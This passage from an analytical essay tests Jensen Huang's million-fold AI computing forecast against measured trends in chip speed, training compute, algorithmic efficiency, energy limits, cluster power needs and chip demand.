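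Algorithmic efficiency also differs from the price of using AI. Epoch's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That figure covers the cost of running a finished model, so it also reflects cheaper chips and smaller models, whereas Ho and colleagues counted only the operations used in training.

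At 13-fold a year, the price of a fixed level of AI ability would fall a million-fold in about five and a half years. If Huang meant that price, his forecast looks conservative. But he was usually talking about computing, and the latest models can stay expensive while last year's abilities become cheap.

### The rates side by side

The rows in this table overlap, so multiplying them would count some gains twice. Training compute, for example, already includes the gains from faster chips and larger clusters.

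| Quantity | Period | Yearly rate | Ten-year factor | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU speed, FP16 | 2007–2025 | 1.62 | 125 | Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 |
| The same, with sparsity | 2007–2025 | 1.73 | 240 | Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 |
| Huang's law | 2016–2024 | 2.38 | 5,800 | Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 |
| AI chip speed, FP16, several makers | Up to 2024 | 1.36 | 22 | Epoch AI, in Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 |
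| Nvidia GPU performance per dollar, FP16 | 2007–2025 | 1.41 | 31 | Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | Since 2023 | 1.49 | 54 | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| Leading AI supercomputers | Up to 2025 | 2.5 | 9,500 | Epoch AI, in Superintelligence, 2025 |
| Largest AI data centre | 2024–2026 | 3.3 | 150,000 | Epoch AI, June 2026 |
| Total AI computing capacity | Since 2022 | 3.3 | 150,000 | Epoch AI, in Emberson |
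| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5 | 9,500 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Capacity for agentic inference | One year | 4.6 | 4.2 million | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| Training compute, AI models | Since 2010 | 4.4 | 2.7 million | Epoch AI |
| Training compute, frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5 | 9.8 million | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Up to 2025 | 6 (1 to 50) | 60 million | Ho and colleagues, December 2025 |
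| Cheapness of a given benchmark score | Up to 2026 | 13 | 138 billion | Epoch AI, September 2026 |

### The first two years

Fourfold a year requires 16-fold growth between November 2024, when Huang spoke at SC24, and November 2026.

Chips have not improved at anything close to the rate Huang forecast. The H100, Nvidia's main AI chip for most of 2024, has a peak of 1,979 TFLOPS at FP8 without sparsity. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the B300 of 2025 reaches 4,500 at FP8 and 14,000 at FP4. That is a 2.3-fold gain at FP8, or a sevenfold gain if the B300's FP4 speed is compared with the H100's FP8 speed. American export rules adjust for the format by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits. By that measure, the B300 is 3.5 times as powerful as the H200, a later version of the H100. At FP4, the B300 is only 1.4 times as fast as the B200, which Nvidia had already announced by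 November 2024. These comparisons leave out Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, which recently began shipping and should show larger gains.

The computing capacity of the largest data centre has grown at almost exactly the forecast pace. In November 2024 the largest was xAI's Colossus 1, with the capacity of 100,000 H100s. By November 2026 its successor, Colossus 2, had the capacity of 1.5 million, a 15-fold increase. If performance per dollar rose by 49% a year, better chips account for a factor of about 2.2, and the owner had to spend roughly seven times as much on chips.

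The choice of dates makes this result look high, because Colossus 2 had only recently taken the record. Epoch AI's fitted trend gives 11-fold growth over two years. Epoch also expected no data centre to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. By November 2027, Huang's rate requires a site with the equivalent of 6.4 million H100s, but Epoch projects that the largest will have the equivalent of 3.5 million.

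The industry's total computing capacity has probably already fallen behind the forecast. If it grew 2.6- to 3.3-fold a year, it would have grown about 7- to 11-fold in two years.

The measured growth in training runs depends on what companies disclose. In mid-2026 Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 17 times Huang's estimate for the OpenAI model. The largest run by November 2024 was at least as big as that model's, so known runs had grown at most about 17-fold since then. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and no known run had passed it a year later.

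Anthropic's recent disclosure makes further growth look less certain. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of its Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the company clarified that this figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter on that post noted that the largest Claude models could have used more, since the figure applies only to "most" of the models.

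Even so, 10^26 is only about three times Huang's 2024 estimate for the OpenAI model, and some of the models trained with less than that were among the most capable of their time. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing used to train Claude and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. If estimates for other secretive developers are also too high, training compute has been growing more slowly than fivefold a year.

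Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Colossus 2 at full speed could complete a final training run of around 10^26 operations in under ten hours, so such runs can account for little of that spending. The rest must have paid for other work, such as experiments and running models for customers.

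## What a second million-fold would require

If Nvidia's chips keep improving by 62% a year, they will be about 125 times faster in ten years. A million-fold gain would then require another factor of 8,000 from networks, software, better methods or more chips. The chips may not reach even 125 times, because some of Nvidia's past gains came from steps it can't repeat.

In a 2024 comment under the Tom's Hardware article on Huang's Dubai talk, a reader called bit_user described shorter number formats, tensor units and sparsity as one-time gains. The reader predicted a tenfold or perhaps hundredfold improvement over the next decade.

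### Shorter numbers and smaller transistors

A number needs at least one bit, so a chip that already works at FP4 can halve the number of bits only twice more. By the usual rule that each halving doubles the speed, the total gain would be a factor of four. If the hardware needed for a multiplication shrinks with the square of the number of bits, as it does in simple circuits, the gain would be a factor of 16.

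Number formats may not be able to keep shrinking. A 4-bit number can take 16 values and a 2-bit number only four. Del Sozzo and colleagues call continued shrinking implausible on both physical and functional grounds. Some models do work with very small formats, however. The *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) describes a language model that Microsoft researchers trained with parameters that could only be −1, 0 or 1. It performed about as well as ordinary models of its size, but it had just two billion parameters, and the values passing between its layers still took eight bits each.

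Smaller transistors offer little more. The chip industry's 2022 roadmap has the spacing between transistor gates shrinking from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037.

### The energy limit

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how many operations per joule a chip of the present kind could ever perform. They split the energy of one 4-bit operation into two parts, one for switching transistors and one for charging the wires between them:

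*E* = *Q* × *N* + *C* × *L* × *N* × *V*²

*Q* is the energy lost each time a transistor switches. *N* is the number of transistors that switch per operation, and the researchers assumed that each switch charges one wire. *C* is the wire's capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) per metre, *L* is its length and *V* is the voltage.

They gave each quantity a range. For *Q* they started from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum heat released by erasing one bit, and added a margin for reliability. For *N* they took 30 as the minimum for an ideal multiplier and 3,000 for one with a realistic amount of control circuitry. They then repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges.

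The resulting distribution was centred on 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues estimated that this is 207 times the efficiency of the H100, after converting to 16-bit arithmetic. The range within one standard deviation is about 40-fold to 1,000-fold. Even if every quantity took the most favourable value in its range, the gain would be less than 50,000-fold.

Newer chips have closed little of this gap. The B300 performs 14,000 trillion FP4 operations per second on 1,100 watts, and the estimated limit for 4-bit arithmetic is about 370 times higher.

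The calculation leaves out reversible logic (which would recover energy instead of losing it as heat), optical connections, and chips that compute inside their memory. Any of these could raise the limit. But the calculation counts mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic unit, so the limit for a whole chip may be lower.

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the FP16 speed per watt of Nvidia's best GPUs grew 55% a year. At that pace, a 207-fold gain would take 12 years, so limits on energy efficiency need not stop the chip trend within the decade. They would stop a pace closer to the "hyper Moore's Law" that Huang described in Wallstreetcn and on *No Priors*, because cutting energy by a factor of two or three every year would use up the 207-fold gain in five to eight years. Chips alone could not supply all of the saving, but Huang was talking about whole systems, so better software could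 supply part of it.

The limit also restricts how cheap computing can get. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. If future chips cost nothing and were 207 times as efficient, the same computing would cost about $14.50 in electricity, a 2,300-fold fall from about $33,000. To make AI a million times cheaper at today's electricity prices, better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of about 440.

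### Memory and the case for co-design

Moving data takes far more energy than doing arithmetic on it. By Ho and colleagues' figures, fetching a 16-bit number from a chip's external memory takes about 80 picojoules, roughly 500 times as much as one operation on that number.

Memory bandwidth is also falling behind computing speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the ratio of FP16 speed to memory bandwidth grew 32.5% a year, or about 17-fold in a decade. To keep a chip equally busy, a program must do 17 times as many operations with each number it fetches. Training can often manage this by processing many examples at once. Generating text is harder because the chip must fetch the model's parameters again for every new token. If memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, a decade at the past rate brings an eightfold gain per chip instead of 125-fold.

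Nvidia's answer is co-design. Its Grace Blackwell rack links 72 GPUs closely enough to split a model across their memories and read all the parts at once. In his 2026 Stanford lecture, Huang said this system was 50 times faster than the previous generation after two years, compared with a twofold gain from Moore's law. The AI Corner applies the claim to token generation and also reports a 50-fold gain in tokens per watt.

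The 50-fold figure describes inference, probably on models that suit the new rack. Peak speed per GPU rose only fivefold, so most of the remaining tenfold gain must have come from memory, networking and software. Epoch AI's industry-wide data on agentic inference show a similar but much smaller effect, perhaps because they include older chips.

A 50-fold gain every two years would compound to about 300 million-fold in a decade. Huang's range for the past decade, 100,000-fold to a million-fold, works out to between 10-fold and 16-fold every two years, so by his figures Grace Blackwell was an unusually large step. Part of that step came from closely linking 72 GPUs instead of eight, and repeating that ninefold increase would mean linking about 650.

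Networks matter as much as Nvidia claims. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Nvidia CTO Michael Kagan*, Kagan explained that if a job takes one GPU a second, a thousand GPUs could in principle finish it in a millisecond, but they then have to exchange results. If some messages arrive late, every GPU waits, and it may be worth splitting the job only ten ways. Kagan also said that one building holds about 100,000 GPUs, which now need about a gigawatt of power. Larger jobs have to span several sites, and the speed of light adds unavoidable delays between them.

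### A cluster a million times larger

xAI's Colossus had 100,000 H100s in 2024. A cluster a million times as powerful, built from chips 125 times as fast as an H100, would need 8,000 times as many chips, or 800 million.

If each chip draws 1.1 kilowatts, like the B300, the cluster draws 880 gigawatts. It would use about 7,700 terawatt-hours a year, 16 times as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025. The 2025 figure, about 485 terawatt-hours, comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), as reported in Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026).

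The true figure would be higher because this counts only the chips' power. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in August 2024, puts peak demand at 1,700 watts for each 700-watt H100, including networks, cooling and other equipment. With the same overhead, the cluster would need about 2,100 gigawatts, while all the power stations in the United States have a combined capacity of about 1,200 gigawatts. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $24 trillion.

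At SC24, Huang seemed to forecast a cluster that performs a million times more operations. Better methods cannot add operations, but they would greatly reduce the computing needed to build the AI that such a cluster could produce with 2024 methods. The table shows how many chips that AI would take.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Ten-year factor | Chips needed | Power for the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
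| None | 1 | 800 million | 880 gigawatts |
| 1.68-fold, the older estimate from image recognition | 180 | 4.4 million | 4.9 gigawatts |
| 2.46-fold | 8,000 | 100,000 | 110 megawatts |
| Sixfold, the 2025 estimate | 60 million | 13 | 14 kilowatts |

At the older rate, the cluster would be about as large as the biggest data-centre campus Epoch AI thought likely by 2030. If methods improve about 2.5-fold a year, it would need no more chips than Colossus had.

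The last row is best read as a reason not to extrapolate the sixfold rate for ten years. If part of that gain depends on ever larger training runs, a developer who stopped building larger clusters would lose that part. The forecast is therefore most sensitive to the quantity that researchers have measured least well.

### Before and after 2030

Huang's fourfold yearly growth looks far easier to sustain until 2030 than until 2034. Epoch AI examined whether power, chip production, training data or communication delays would stop training compute from growing at that rate. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 6,700 times Huang's estimate for the OpenAI model, more than the roughly 4,100-fold increase that six years of fourfold growth requires.

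Such a training run would be 5,000 times as large as the one for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected it to need only about 200 times the power, or 6 gigawatts, because chips would be four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would double that efficiency, and the run would last three times as long. One developer might get between 2 and 45 gigawatts by linking data centres in different regions.

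Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, again found that the trends could continue to 2030. It listed a change in investors' mood, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown. The saving from longer training runs may already be shrinking, though. In *Power demands of frontier AI training*, Epoch AI expected the length of runs to grow by 10% to 20% a year, down from 26% to 50% in the past, because developers don't want to be stuck with old methods mid-run.

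A million times Huang's 2024 estimate is 3 × 10^31 FLOP, or 150 times the run that Epoch AI considered feasible for 2030. If efficiency kept improving at the 28% a year that Epoch AI measured, and runs did not get longer, a run of that size in 2034 would need about 340 gigawatts. At the MIT team's 55% a year, it would need about 150 gigawatts. The United States generated an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023.

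Such a training run might also take too long, however many chips the developer had. A model learns from one batch of data after another, and each batch takes a minimum time to pass through the model's layers and between the chips. Larger batches reduce the number needed, but beyond a certain size they bring little further benefit. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* put the resulting "latency wall" at 2 × 10^31 FLOP, just below what a million-fold increase requires. Faster connections or a way to use much larger batches could raise this limit.

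In its latest projection, the IEA expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). A successor to Colossus that was on pace for a million-fold gain would have about 22 million chips in 2030 and use about 210 terawatt-hours, a fifth of the projected total for all data centres, and four years later it would need 36 times as much electricity as in 2030.

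### Whether faster chips mean fewer chips

In Dubai in February 2024, Huang cited the million-fold gain in an argument about spending on AI. Sam Altman was reportedly seeking $5 trillion to $7 trillion, several times the size of the semiconductor industry, which Tom's Hardware put at about $1 trillion a year. Huang joked that $7 trillion would buy "apparently all the GPUs". At $30,000 each, that would be about 230 million GPUs.

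His serious answer was that computers would get faster, so "the total amount that you need is not going to be as much". The number of chips the world needs is the amount of computing it wants divided by the speed of a chip. If demand stays fixed, faster chips mean fewer chips. But if demand grows fourfold a year and chip speed grows 62% a year, the number of chips must grow about 2.5-fold a year.

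Huang probably did not believe demand was fixed. According to Coconote's *Jensen Huang on AI and Future Technologies*, he predicted in the same answer that the world's data centres, then worth about $1 trillion, would be worth $2 trillion within four or five years. A month later, at Stanford, he described demand as growing much faster than computing power. Read charitably, he meant only that planners who ignore progress will buy too many chips. That is true, but it doesn't show that $7 trillion was too much.

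Since then, buyers have responded to faster chips by buying more of them. Nvidia's revenue rose from $60.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024 to $130.5 billion in the next, according to its annual results. This is imperfect evidence of demand, because Nvidia invests in some of its own customers. In a public interview transcribed in the Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI* (2026), the journalist Becky Quick mentioned the complaint that such deals are circular. Huang replied that for every dollar Nvidia put into a company like the cloud provider CoreWeave, the company had to raise another nine.

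Sales of a rival chip avoid that problem. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom shipped Google about 65% more of Google's own TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, even though each chip was about a fifth faster on average. The total computing power of those shipments doubled.

Huang now argues that demand is soaring. In the Milken interview in May 2026, he said that AI agents need about 1,000 times as much computation as earlier generative AI, and that 100 times as many people want to use it. He added that GPUs Nvidia had sold four or five years earlier were rising in price. Those older GPUs should have been the first to lose value if faster chips had reduced the need for chips.

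He went further in the Stanford lecture, where The AI Corner quotes him as saying that computing will probably need "a thousand times more" energy and that he could be off by "a couple of orders of magnitude". The lecture's official description, reproduced in Video Highlight's *Jensen Huang from NVIDIA on the Compute Behind Intelligence*, also gives a roughly thousandfold increase. He set no date. A thousand times what data centres used in 2025 would be more than 100 times all the electricity the United States generated in 2023. Energy use can rise while chips become more efficient only if demand for computing grows faster than efficiency, and the argument against Altman's plan requires the opposite.

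Both arguments suit Nvidia. Altman's factories could have supplied its competitors, and a commenter on the Tom's Hardware article, digitalgriffin, summed up Huang's answer as "Don't give our competitor money." A forecast of soaring demand encourages customers to order more GPUs and investors to pay for them.

Nvidia's commercial interest does not make its claims false, and outsiders can check its chips. Customers run them every day, and MLPerf times them on fixed tasks. Checks of peak speed are less independent, because the MIT team took most of its specifications from Nvidia's own documents and had to infer some values for the newest chips. Even with this data, the team found much slower growth than Huang's chart implies. Nobody can check future demand or algorithms in the same way, and the million-fold forecast depends on them far more than on the chips.
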